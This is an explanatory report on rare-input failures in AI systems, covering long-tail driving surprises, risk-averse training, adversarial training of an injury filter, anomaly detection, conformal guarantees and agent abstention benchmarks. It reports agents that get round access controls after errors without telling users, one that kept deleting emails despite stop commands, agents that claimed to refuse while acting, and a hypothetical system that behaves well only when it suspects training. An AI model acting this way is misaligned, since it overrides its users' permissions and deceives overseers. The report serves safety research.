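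| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Miles between surprises of any kind | 1 million | 1 million |
| Kinds seen in a billion test miles | All, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after engineers fix those kinds | Practically none left | 1.01 million |
| Good–Turing chance that the next surprise is new | Almost 0% | 99% |
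| Miles needed to halve the rate by fixing each kind once seen | 69 million | 69 billion |

At the start, the two worlds can be distinguished by the share of surprises that are new, but not by the number of surprises per mile. In the second world, the work done over a billion miles lengthens the gap between surprises by only 1%. Halving the rate of surprises would take about 360 years at Waymo's mid-2026 pace.

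The figure of 100,000 is invented, and Koopman assumes that each repair fixes only one kind of surprise. If one repair fixed ten similar kinds, the same billion miles would remove about 10% of the surprises instead of 1%. Koopman accepts in a blog post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), that identifying broader classes of unusual situations from road data will help.

More recently, Koopman argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that a repair may not fix even one kind of surprise. He cites a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. Many surprises are new combinations of things a car has seen many times, such as people, poles and stop signs. Koopman thinks the practical question is whether engineers can catch enough of these cases to make the remaining risk acceptable. He expects that to take at least a decade,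 if it is possible at all.

### Worst-case planning and its critics

People who can't estimate a probability can still choose by comparing the worst result of each option. Suppose a company deciding whether to release an AI system faces these gains and losses.

| | Nothing unforeseen happens | Every copy fails in the same unforeseen way |
|---|---|---|
| Release everywhere | 100 | −10,000 |
| Release with a cap on losses | 40 | −50 |
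| No release | 0 | 0 |

A worst-case planner chooses not to release, because the worst result of not releasing is 0. Lee and colleagues object that black swans make this rule far too conservative, because planners who must allow for every conceivable disaster end up avoiding all risky activity.

The rule can also justify the opposite choice, because anyone free to invent scenarios can get the answer they want. An advocate of release could add an epidemic that only this system can stop, with a loss of 20,000 for no release, 15,000 for a capped release and zero for full release. Full release would then have the smallest worst-case loss.

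One reply is to compare regrets, meaning how far each option falls short of the best one in each column. Before the epidemic is added to the table, the largest regret is 10,000 for full release, 60 for capped release and 100 for no release, so the planner chooses capped release. This choice is more sensible than refusing every risk, but adding the epidemic makes full release the best choice again.

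Others would restrict when the rule applies. "The Precautionary Principle", a 2014 paper that Taleb co-wrote, reserves the principle for harm that is irreversible and could spread through a whole system. That rules out most everyday uses, but it doesn't settle cases in which both action and inaction could lead to ruin. Planners could also require a plausible mechanism for every scenario, whether the disaster would follow from action or inaction. This would exclude the more fanciful epidemics, but also any disaster whose mechanism nobody has thought of.

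Taleb replies that nobody needs evidence that water is poisonous to refuse it, so people should demand evidence of safety. This works when refusing does little harm, but someone dying of thirst has to consider how likely the water is to be poisonous. Worst-case planning therefore still depends on a rough judgement of which scenarios are credible, even if nobody puts a number on it.

### Caps and staged release

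A cap on exposure limits the loss whatever the cause, so it depends less on imagining specific events in advance. Taleb recommends caps because they make the unknown part of the tail matter less. For example, a cap of 100 has this effect for a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1.

| Exponent | Average loss without a cap | Average loss with a cap of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.99 |
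| 1.1 | 11 | 4.7 |
| 1 | Infinite | 5.6 |

Someone who has no idea which row is right can still budget for an average loss of about 6. A company could cap an agent's losses by limiting how much it can spend or which files it can change. But Taleb notes that an insurer can cap every claim and still face an enormous total. Copies of one model can all reach their limits at once, so the cap has to apply to their total losses. The cap also works only if it covers every way of doing harm, and the managers in the access token example mistakenly thought they already had one.

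Staged release limits exposure while the developer learns what kinds of incident occur. A developer might start with 1,000 users and expand only if few new kinds appear. The Good–Toulmin estimate becomes unstable when the new incidents outnumber the old, which is a reason to double the number of users at each stage instead of multiplying it by ten. Growing from 1,000 users to a million would then take ten doublings.

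A developer who checks the estimate every day and expands deployment as soon as it is low enough will often be acting on an estimate that is low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) presents an estimate that remains valid however often testers check it and whenever they decide to stop.

Without a cap, staged release offers little protection against a failure that is catastrophic the first time it happens. It can also miss failures that appear only at full scale. For example, with the invented timings used earlier for the San Francisco blackout, a trial with 100 cars would have kept about 17 of Waymo's 70 remote operators busy, so no queue would have formed.

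## Can training make a system dependable on rare inputs?

Training can make a system fail much less often on rare inputs that its developers can collect, generate or discover by attacking it. Developers can change the quantity that training minimises, add rare cases to the data, or search for failures and train on what they find. Each method has worked in experiments, mostly on small models or in simulation. Nobody has shown that any of them removes kinds of failure that the training did not cover.

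### Minimising the worst losses instead of the average

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which gives rare cases little weight. An alternative is to minimise the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on 95 cases, 1 on four cases and 50 on the last one. Its average loss is 0.635, but the average over the worst 5% is

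$$\frac{4\times 1+50}{5}=10.8$$

A change can improve one measure while worsening the other. If a change raised each of the 95 small losses to 0.3 and cut the largest from 50 to 35, the average would rise to 0.675, so ordinary training would reject it. The worst-5% average would fall to 7.8, so training on CVaR would accept it.

Programs usually calculate CVaR with a formula that avoids sorting the cases:

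$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_{\eta}\left\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,E\big[\max(L-\eta,\,0)\big]\right\}$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is a threshold that training adjusts along with the model. In the example, a threshold of 1 is one of the best choices. Only the loss of 50 exceeds it, by 49, so the average excess over the 100 cases is 0.49. The formula then gives 1 + 0.49/0.05 = 10.8, as before.

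CVaR is a special case of distributionally robust optimisation, which prepares a model for the least favourable of many possible mixtures of its training cases. It minimises

$$\max_{Q:\,D(Q\|P)\le\rho}\;E_{Q}[\ell]$$

where $P$ is the training distribution, $Q$ is a reweighted version of it, $D$ measures how far apart they are, and $\rho$ limits that distance. CVaR comes from a rule that no case's weight may rise above $1/\alpha$ times its original value. With 100 cases and $\alpha$ at 5%, each weight can rise from 1% to 20%. The least favourable mixture puts 20% on each of the five worst cases, which gives 10.8 once more.

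*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) explains why this can help groups that nobody has labelled. The worst-5% average is an upper limit on the average loss of any group that makes up at least 5% of the data. Developers who make it small therefore protect every such group, which might include night driving, without having to label the night images. But a group that makes up 1% of the data could still have an average loss of 50. Reweighting also can't help with a situation that is missing from the data, because there are no examples of it to reweight.

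### Too few samples and wrong labels

Training on the worst cases wastes most of the data. In reinforcement learning, the usual method plays a batch of runs and learns only from the worst fraction, $\alpha$. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) used batches of 20 runs, so with $\alpha$ at 10% an agent would learn from two of them. If $\alpha$ were one in a million, only about one batch in 50,000 would contain a run from that worst fraction.

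Discarding the good runs can also stop an agent from learning anything. In one of Luo and Delage's tasks, a maze, the agent loses a point for each step and gains ten for reaching the exit. The shortest route crosses a square with a random reward that can be very large or very negative, so a cautious agent should take a longer route around it. Early in training, so many runs failed to find the exit that the worst tenth all had the same score, which gave the agent nothing to compare. The standard method discarded any run that did reach the exit, and it never learned a reasonable route.

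Luo and Delage added a second objective that uses every run, and their agent soon took the safe route consistently. It also did best at landing a simulated spacecraft and balancing a pole. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which named the problem "blindness to success", instead proposed a method that starts by training on nearly all the runs, gradually narrows to the worst ones, and deliberately samples risky conditions. This sampling requires a simulator whose conditions the developers can control.

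These tasks are much easier than preventing a real disaster. In all three of Luo and Delage's tasks, the danger is normally distributed noise in a fixed place that the agent can visit any number of times. A long-tailed danger that appeared once in a million runs would give the agent far less to learn from.

A case can also have a high loss because its label is wrong. Zhai and colleagues trained models on 5,049 records to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Two distributionally robust methods did worse than ordinary training, even for the demographic group on which each model was least accurate. The researchers then removed the 1,000 records that were hardest to fit, and both methods did well. Both did badly again when the researchers flipped 20% of the remaining labels, which barely affected ordinary training.

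Their solution is to ignore the small share of examples with the highest losses and train on the worst of the rest. This improved results on three datasets, but it could discard the disaster that developers want to prevent. In the worked example, ignoring the top 1% removes the loss of 50. The worst-5% average then falls from 10.8 to about 0.8, although the model is no better. Developers can't tell from the size of a loss whether the case is a labelling mistake or a real catastrophe, so someone has to examine the case itself.

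### CVaR in language models

*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applied CVaR to reinforcement learning from human feedback by training a model on its worst answers. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, measured how much the choice of $\alpha$ matters. They used prompts that can lead a model to write toxic text, and scored toxicity from 0 to 1 with a classifier. The figures below are for a very small model with 70 million parameters.

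| Share of worst answers used in training | Average toxicity, worst 20% of answers | Average toxicity, worst 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| No such training | 0.460 | 0.400 |
| 90% | 0.292 | 0.094 |
| 50% | 0.174 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.105 | 0.086 |

The three trained versions are about equally toxic over the worst 80% of answers, but over the worst 20%, one is nearly three times as toxic as another. Reporting only a broad average would have hidden this difference.

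In another task, writing positive film reviews, training on the worst 10% of answers instead of the worst 90% raised the score for the worst fifth of reviews from 0.29 to 0.66, but lowered the score for the worst 80% from 0.89 to 0.79. Both differences are uncertain because results varied widely between runs. Since the right level of caution depends on the use, Liu and colleagues also trained a single model whose level could be adjusted. It did about as well as models trained separately for each level.

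The experiments never looked at a tail smaller than the worst 10% of answers, which is far from one in a million. The method also selects the worst answers to each prompt and then averages over prompts, so it gives no extra weight to a strange prompt that one user in a million sends. It is therefore better suited to preventing occasional bad answers to familiar prompts than to handling unfamiliar ones.

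Other researchers have used distributionally robust training to improve reasoning. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) sorted problems by how often a model solved them and gave persistently hard groups more weight. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts rose by about 10% in relative terms. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) put more weight on difficult parts of each response, which raised scores by 4.4 percentage points on a mathematics test and 2.7 on a coding test. These gains in ability are useful but provide little evidence about safety.

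### Generating dangerous driving scenes

Developers can also change the training data instead of the objective. Real near-collisions are rare and dangerous to stage, so most of the recent research on driving uses generated ones.

*CriticalScenes* (2026) starts from recordings of ordinary driving. It adds a threat, such as a vehicle on a collision course, renders the new scene realistically, and works out a safe response for the driving system to learn. After training on these scenes, the driving system SparseDrive crashed in 28.2% of the dangerous scenes in NeuroNCAP, a simulated test, down from 52.7%. The improvement was different for a second driving system.

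Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, generated training scenes that targeted each driving system's weaknesses. They trained a simplified copy of the system's path planner and used it to calculate which movements of other road users would cause a crash. They then produced realistic images of only those scenes and trained the original system on them. On NeuroNCAP, the collision rate fell from 28.0% to 12.2% for SparseDrive and from 37.5% to 19.2% for another system, DiffusionDrive. Performance in ordinary driving stayed about the same.

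SparseDrive started with a success rate of 52.7% in one study and 28.0% in the other, so the set-ups must have differed and the results don't show which method is better. Both studies measured success in simulation, and even the best system still crashed in about one dangerous scene in eight.

Generated data can also help a system recognise a rare object. *M4World* (2026) adapted a simulator using a few clips of a truck carrying trees, then used it to generate many more in varied conditions. A detector trained on the generated clips found such trucks much more often and was about as good as before at finding ordinary objects. But somebody first had to know that tree-carrying trucks were a problem, and *M4World* notes that people usually define such cases one at a time.

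Training on too many dangerous scenes could make a self-driving car drive badly in ordinary traffic. *Lamarck's Driving School* (2026) warns that this kind of training may bias a system towards the worst case. Suppose a neighbouring car that drifts towards the lane cuts in dangerously once in 100 times on real roads, but half the time in the generated scenes. A self-driving car that had learned the second rate might brake hard at every drift. On real roads, it would brake unnecessarily 99 times in 100, and the car behind might hit it.

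### Can a simulator produce what nobody imagined?

In February 2026 Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, which generates driving scenes as the car's cameras and laser sensors would record them. The company built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a huge and varied collection of videos, so the Waymo model can show things Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado, an elephant or a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur. Engineers can describe a scene in words, rearrange the road and the traffic, or change what the car does in a recorded drive. Waymo's announcement gives no figures for how much the model has improved its cars' driving.

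The fleet had never encountered the elephant, but an engineer still had to request it. In an older approach, safety experts design types of situations, such as a car cutting in, and software varies the speeds and positions. *Learning Realistic Traffic Agents in Closed-loop* (2023) calls this approach the industry standard. It produces many versions of dangers the experts already knew about.

A search can go further because nobody has to specify in advance what should cause a crash. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes*, point out that most searches start from a recorded scene and change how other road users behave, which finds little if nobody is close enough to interact. They trained a generator to create realistic starting scenes and rewarded it when these led to trouble. Across 12 combinations of driving system and traffic behaviour, it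 produced far more collisions that were the tested car's fault. Some of its scenes may be ones that no engineer would have listed.

The search is limited to what the simulator can represent. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that a generated world can look convincing but leave out rare interactions or how the car's behaviour affects others. A car trained in such a world might learn to force its way into traffic because the simulated drivers always give way.

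The search also finds only the kinds of failure that its score counts. If the score counts only collisions, the search will miss a car that drives through an empty closed lane. Waymo's cars made this kind of error in November 2026, nine months after the company announced its world model. That simulator can produce a tornado, but it evidently did not prevent this much more ordinary failure. Outsiders don't know whether Waymo had simulated such closures.

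### Training against human attackers

Adversarial training means searching for inputs on which a system fails, training on them, and searching again. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research tested whether this could produce very high reliability, using a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. A language model continued a short story by one sentence, and a second model, the filter, had to block any sentence in which somebody got hurt.

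The researchers first trained the filter on about 166,000 labelled story extracts, then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each. In the first round, contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the filter would miss. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased these examples. In the third, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the filter and suggested replacements.

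Contractors took about twice as long to fool the final filter. They needed 26 minutes with the tool, up from 13, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20. The failures also became less blatant. The worst example in a sample from the first filter revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the worst from the final filter only implied that somebody's father had died earlier.

The researchers could not detect any improvement on ordinary text. They collected 100,033 new extracts, of which 2,447 contained an injury, and every version of the filter missed two or three of these. Much of this reliability came from blocking any sentence with more than about a 0.2% estimated chance of containing an injury. The filter therefore rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, but raters found the stories just as good because the language model could write another sentence. This approach would not work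 with a system that has to give one particular answer.

### Automated search for bad outputs

Later work automated the search. For example, a program designed each of Seyam and colleagues' driving scenes to make a particular system crash. For language models, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, searched for bad answers rather than the questions that provoke them.

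Ordinary reinforcement learning directly discourages a bad answer only when the model happens to give it. If a model gives one bad answer in 100,000 and each training step samples 1,000 answers, a bad answer appears about once every 100 steps. As the model improves, its remaining failures appear less often in training, so it has fewer chances to learn from them.

Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to give the bad answers the first was most likely to give. They used importance sampling to correct for the difference between the two models, then trained the first model to make those answers less likely. In a small test limited to two-token answers, they could calculate the exact chance of a swear word. That chance fell quickly and then levelled off under ordinary training, while the new method kept reducing it to a much lower level with no loss of average quality.

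The method also gave a better balance between average quality and bad answers on two larger models, although the largest had only a billion parameters. For a fair comparison, the researchers updated the main model half as many times as they did with the other methods. They expect the method to help less when ordinary training could still improve the model a lot. It may also work less well on a model that starts out well behaved, because the second model would have few bad answers to learn from. At a larger scale, the second model would be dangerous if somebody stole it.

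### Failures that the search misses

The Alignment Research Center objects that adversarial training can remove only failures somebody finds. Users will try inputs the developers never considered, and some will search for failures with more resources than the developers had. A capable system with harmful aims might also behave well whenever it suspects it is in training.

Such a system could act harmfully at random, without needing to recognise when it is being trained. The harmful acts could be too rare for developers to see in training but frequent enough that at least one would probably happen in use.

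Training on some failures may also remove others that nobody has found, and Ziegler and colleagues have some evidence for this. Filters trained on handwritten and paraphrased attacks were harder to fool with the highlighting tool, even before they were trained on any examples made with it. But those attacks were similar to the ones used in training. When the researchers tried other tricks themselves, they got more blatant injuries past the filters than the contractors had.

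How much the objection matters also depends on how many kinds of failure there are. In Koopman's hypothetical example, finding and fixing surprises works well if there are 100 kinds but achieves almost nothing if there are 100,000. Neither case covers a system that deliberately hides its failures, because more searching gives it more chances to recognise a test.

The Alignment Research Center's own answer is to estimate a model's chance of catastrophe from its internal workings and train the model to lower that estimate, but so far such estimates work only on tiny or untrained networks. Schwarzer and Niekum's training for predictable failures doesn't avoid the objection either, because they tested it only on known kinds of attack.

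### From attacks to natural rare events

Resistance to attack should carry over to natural events when both expose the same weakness. A car that reacts too slowly to vehicles cutting in can crash whether a search program or a careless driver caused the cut-in. But an attacker looks for whatever fools the system most easily, and such inputs may rarely occur by accident. Ziegler and colleagues note that most adversarial training of image classifiers protects against very small changes to a picture. A picture of a stop sign printed on a shirt differs much more than that from a picture of a real one, so this training gives little reason to expect the system to respond correctly to the shirt.

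The experiments give only indirect evidence. Ziegler and colleagues' test on ordinary text was too small to show whether adversarial training made natural failures rarer. Two misses in 2,447 are compatible with any miss rate from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so the training could have made these failures several times rarer without noticeably changing the result.

Results in driving are more encouraging, since training a system on scenes designed to defeat it also reduced its crashes on NeuroNCAP. But those test scenes were staged dangers too, and the benefit was partly specific to each system. When Seyam and colleagues trained DiffusionDrive on scenes designed to defeat SparseDrive, its collision rate fell by 6.7 percentage points, compared with 18.3 when it trained on scenes designed to defeat DiffusionDrive itself. If using scenes designed for a different system can remove almost two thirds of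 the benefit, moving from generated scenes to real roads might remove a lot of it as well.

Making rare bad answers less likely may also protect a model against attacks. Zhao and colleagues' method for doing this seemed to make models harder to attack with strings of nonsense text, but the test used only ten prompts, and the training data already included some hostile ones. A more direct test of whether protection carries over would train a system on attacks alone and then measure it on real accidents and near misses that the attackers had never seen.

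## What should a system do when it meets a situation it does not recognise?

A system in an unfamiliar situation should detect that it is unfamiliar and switch to a fallback, a cautious default action such as stopping or asking a person. If it fails to detect this, limits set in advance should contain the damage. Its developers should then learn from the event. Anomaly detectors currently miss unfamiliar inputs that resemble familiar ones, AI agents often carry on when they should stop, and no fallback is safe in every situation. Limits on what a system can do are the most dependable of these safeguards because they can work even when nobody foresaw the problem.

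### How anomaly detectors score inputs

An anomaly detector gives each input a score for how familiar it looks, and raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold. The simplest detectors use a classifier's own output. A classifier computes a number $z_i$ for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits to probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

*CORE* (2026) describes several scores of this kind. One is the largest probability, which is low when the classifier spreads probability over several classes. Another, the energy score, is the logarithm of the sum in the softmax denominator, which is low when every class has a low logit. The same input can score low on one and high on the other.

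| Logits for three classes | Largest probability | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 0 | 98% | 5.0 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 67% | 2.4 |
| 10, 10, 0 | 50% | 10.7 |

The last row could represent a clear photograph of a cat beside a dog. It is the least familiar of the three images by largest probability but the most familiar by energy score.

Other detectors compare an input's features (the activations in a late layer of the network) with those of the training examples. They may measure the distance to the nearest few examples and flag the input if that distance is large.

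An unfamiliar input that produces confident logits will get past any detector that uses only the logits. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) objects more broadly that these detectors test for low confidence or unusual features, which is different from testing whether an input comes from outside the training distribution. Only a few features may separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, and a model trained only on familiar inputs usually can't identify those features. For example, a stop sign printed on a shirt looks like thousands of signs in the training data, so a detector that examines only the sign has no basis for flagging it.

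### A thousand false alarms for each real one

Even a very good detector raises mostly false alarms when the hazard is rare. Suppose a hazard appears in one input in a million, and a detector catches 99% of hazards and wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary inputs. In a million inputs, it will catch the one hazard with 99% probability and raise about 1,000 false alarms. The chance that any given alarm is real is

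$$\frac{0.99\times 10^{-6}}{0.99\times 10^{-6}+0.001\times(1-10^{-6})}\approx 0.001$$

Raising the catch rate to 100% would hardly change this. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall a thousandfold, to about one in a million.

Whether a thousand false alarms are too many depends on the loss each fallback causes. If the hazard would cause a loss of 100,000, as for System B in the earlier example, the detector prevents a loss of about 99,000 per million uses, so it is worth having if each alarm causes a loss of less than about 99. A short delay might easily meet that condition, but an emergency stop in fast traffic might not, because every false alarm would create a new danger.

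People are a poor fallback at this rate. A service with a million requests a day would produce about 1,000 alarms. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing them would take ten people working full-time, and they would find one real hazard each day. Anthropic reports that users sometimes tune out repeated requests for approval from its agents, even when the odds are not this bad.

A second detector could screen the alarms, but if it also flagged a tenth of the first detector's false alarms, about 100 would remain. The 99% catch rate is also hard to verify because natural examples of the hazard are rare. Engineers usually have to test on staged examples, which may be easier to detect than natural ones.

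### Confidence and abstention

A system can also decline to act, or abstain, when its confidence is low. This works only if the confidence means something. A system is calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. If a wrong answer costs $c$ and abstaining costs $a$, a calibrated system should answer only when its confidence exceeds

$$1-\frac{a}{c}$$

If a wrong answer does 50 times as much harm as abstaining, the system should answer only when it is more than 98% confident. If it is overconfident, and is right only 90% of the time when it reports 98% confidence, those answers do five times as much harm on average as abstaining.

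Calibration alone is not enough for a system to decide which answers to withhold. A model that gets 70% of questions right and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether an answer is right or wrong.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) uses agreement between answers as a measure of confidence. A language model answers a question several times and then rates how similar its answers are. If they differ too much, the system replies that it doesn't know. In tests, this kept the error rate within a chosen limit. On a dataset with long answers, the system abstained much less than methods based on the model's word probabilities, and on one with short answers it performed about as well as those methods. It would still fail to catch a mistake that the model makes consistently.

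### What conformal risk control guarantees

The limit on errors in that study comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that use past cases to set a threshold with a statistical guarantee. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended these methods to any loss that has an upper limit and never rises as the system becomes more cautious.

The method needs $n$ calibration cases, for which people know the right answer. Let $\lambda$ be the level of caution, $\hat R_n(\lambda)$ the average loss on those cases, $B$ the largest possible loss and $\alpha$ the average loss that the user will accept. The method chooses the lowest $\lambda$ for which

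$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R_n(\lambda)+\frac{B}{n+1}\le \alpha$$

The term $B/(n+1)$ accounts for the worst possible loss on the next case. Suppose a system can answer or abstain, a wrong answer has a loss of 1, and a correct answer or an abstention has a loss of 0. With 999 calibration cases and a limit of 1%, the condition allows at most nine wrong answers. The system therefore uses the lowest confidence threshold that keeps wrong answers to nine or fewer, both at that threshold and at every higher one.

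The expected loss on the next case is then at most $\alpha$, however bad the model is. The proof requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the old cases and the new one is equally likely. The new case is then no more likely to be difficult than any of the others. In a test on images of growths in the gut, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the share of each growth that the system missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, it missed 9.87% on average.

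A guaranteed 1% limit on errors applies to all questions, including those on which the system abstains. If the system answers only a tenth of them, one answer in ten could be wrong. The errors could also all be on one kind of question.

Limiting the risk of rare and severe failures requires a very large number of calibration cases. Even if the system makes no errors on those cases, the condition requires $B/(n+1)$ to be at most $\alpha$, where $B$ is the worst possible loss, $n$ is the number of calibration cases and $\alpha$ is the acceptable average loss. A limit of one wrong answer in a million therefore requires 999,999 cases. If the worst loss is 100,000 and the acceptable average is 0.01, the method requires about 10 million. If the loss has no upper limit, the method gives no guarantee.

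### Why the guarantee lapses under distribution shift

An unfamiliar situation breaks the assumption of exchangeability, so the guarantee no longer holds when people most need it. Suppose 1% of a car's calibration images show snow, and the system is wrong on half of the snowy images and 0.5% of the rest. Its overall error rate is just under 1%. If winter raises the share of snowy images to 20%, the error rate rises to 10.4%, even though the model and threshold are the same.

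Engineers who know how conditions have changed can reweight the calibration cases, as in importance sampling. If snow became 20 times as common, each snowy image would count 20 times. But only about ten of 999 images would show snow, and one more wrong answer among them would raise the estimated error rate by two percentage points. Reweighting can't help if no calibration image shows snow. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) warns that large weights may require more calibration data, and that capping them generally biases the estimate.

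*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) gives a bound that holds under any shift and reports good results in simulations with sudden changes and gradual drift. The bound can still be too high to be useful if the new conditions differ greatly from the old ones.

Developers can use conformal methods to filter out a language model's doubtful claims, but even small changes after calibration can make such methods unreliable. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) calibrated a filter on one model's claims and tested it on another model's answers. The share of true claims could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models, keeping the questions and the model the same. Changing only the precision of the model's stored numbers, or the randomness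 of its word choice, could break the calibration.

A system can avoid the problem when it causes the shift itself. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) start with a version of an agent known to be safe and limit how far a new version can depart from it. If the old version breaks a rule in 0.1% of its actions, and the new one is never more than five times as likely as the old to take any given action, the new one breaks the rule at most 0.5% of the time. Prinster and colleagues can use data from the old version to find how large this factor can safely be, because they know exactly how the two versions' choices differ. The method assumes that the surroundings stay the same, so it does not protect against outside changes such as a blackout.

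### Do AI agents stop or ask?

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, an agent should complete one task. The other task differs by a single change, such as a missing detail or a broken tool, which means the agent should refuse or ask. An agent that always acts or always refuses fails every pair.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models handled 80.6% of tasks correctly when they should act, but only 59.1% when they should hold back. Only Claude Opus 4.7 did better when it should hold back than when it should act.

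| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and refused or asked | 59.9% |
| Held back without refusing or asking | 17.8% |
| Went ahead without refusing or asking | 19.7% |
| Acted, but told the user it had refused | 2.6% |

When the problem appeared only during the task, 74% of failures came after a tool had already shown the agent the warning sign, so failure to notice was often not the cause. Agents were also no more likely to refuse tasks that would change something than tasks that only asked for information. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

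Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested whether agents can adapt instead of stopping. They took computing tasks that an agent had solved and changed something its solution relied on, such as making a folder read-only, while keeping the task solvable. Across seven models, the average success rate on one set of tasks fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised the change in about 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 worked out the cause in 78.5% and Grok in 55.3%. Telling the agents about the change in advance recovered about 72% of the lost performance.

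Persisting with a task after an error can also be dangerous. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) exposed agents to ordinary errors, such as missing files and web pages that would not load. In 64.9% of 2,000 runs, the agents responded with unsafe behaviour, such as searching places unrelated to the task or getting round access controls. In half of those cases, they didn't tell the user. More reasoning effort did not make this less common.

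The same action could count as a success in one of these studies and as unsafe in the other. Singh and colleagues suggest that an agent could deal with a read-only folder by restoring its own write access, which they would count as successful adaptation. Jha and colleagues list changing access controls as an unsafe behaviour. Whether the change is acceptable depends on who made the folder read-only and why, which the agent may not know. Asking would settle this, but in Singh and colleagues' tests the agent has to recover without human guidance.

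Anthropic found that, in real use, its coding agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests that the agent can sometimes recognise when it is uncertain, though Anthropic cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments. The company trains the agent on ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing, but an agent that paused whenever it was uncertain would be of little use.

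### Choosing a fallback

The safest fallback depends on what the system is doing.

| System | Fallback | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lift | Stop | Passengers have to wait, which is rarely dangerous |
| Driverless car in a city | Stop with hazard lights on | Many cars stopping at once can block a fire engine |
| Driverless car on a motorway | Pull onto the hard shoulder | The car must keep driving while its perception is in doubt |
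| Language model | Say that it doesn't know | Someone may need an answer urgently |
| AI agent halfway through a task | Undo the last steps, then ask | Some steps may be impossible to undo |

A lift can stop safely because it isn't in anyone's way, but a car that stops in its lane on a motorway becomes a hazard to the traffic behind it. The car's fallback is therefore also a driving task, and engineers need to test it as thoroughly as the rest of the system.

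An agent should generally do all its checking first and leave any irreversible step until last. If it cancels a flight and then finds no replacement, the traveller has no flight, and stopping at that point does not help. If it checks for a replacement first, it can stop safely at any time before the cancellation.

Asking a person for help takes up their limited attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that send their questions to the same person. An agent that lacks information can search for it, ask, or continue with other parts of the task. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the answer is in the company's records, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search then has a 40% chance of success. That chance falls to 33% after one failed search and 17% after three, so at some point the agent should stop searching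 and ask.

In their model, the best time to ask depends on more than the agent's own uncertainty. An agent with other work may do better to ask early, because it can keep working while it waits. The person answering also can't choose the best question to answer by ranking each agent's needs separately. A policy that estimated how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other had an average cost 18 to 31% lower than three common rules. But the model assumes that the person's answers are always correct and the agents' searches succeed or fail independently. One event can make every system ask at once, as in San Francisco, where the backlog of requests left robotaxis waiting in junctions.

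Sometimes a person can't stop the system. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe an agent that began deleting a user's emails in bulk and carried on despite repeated commands to stop. A stop button should cut off the agent's access directly, so that the button works even if the agent ignores commands.

### Limiting the damage in advance

A limit on permissions works even if the system doesn't recognise that anything is wrong. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's, but giving it only as much authority as untrusted software. Separate programs that the agent can't override should enforce the limits. For example, an agent that sorts invoices needs permission to read them but not to pay them.

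Such limits also make statistical guarantees easier to obtain. In the earlier example, a worst possible loss of 100,000 required about 10 million calibration cases. If permissions capped the loss at 100, about 10,000 cases would be enough.

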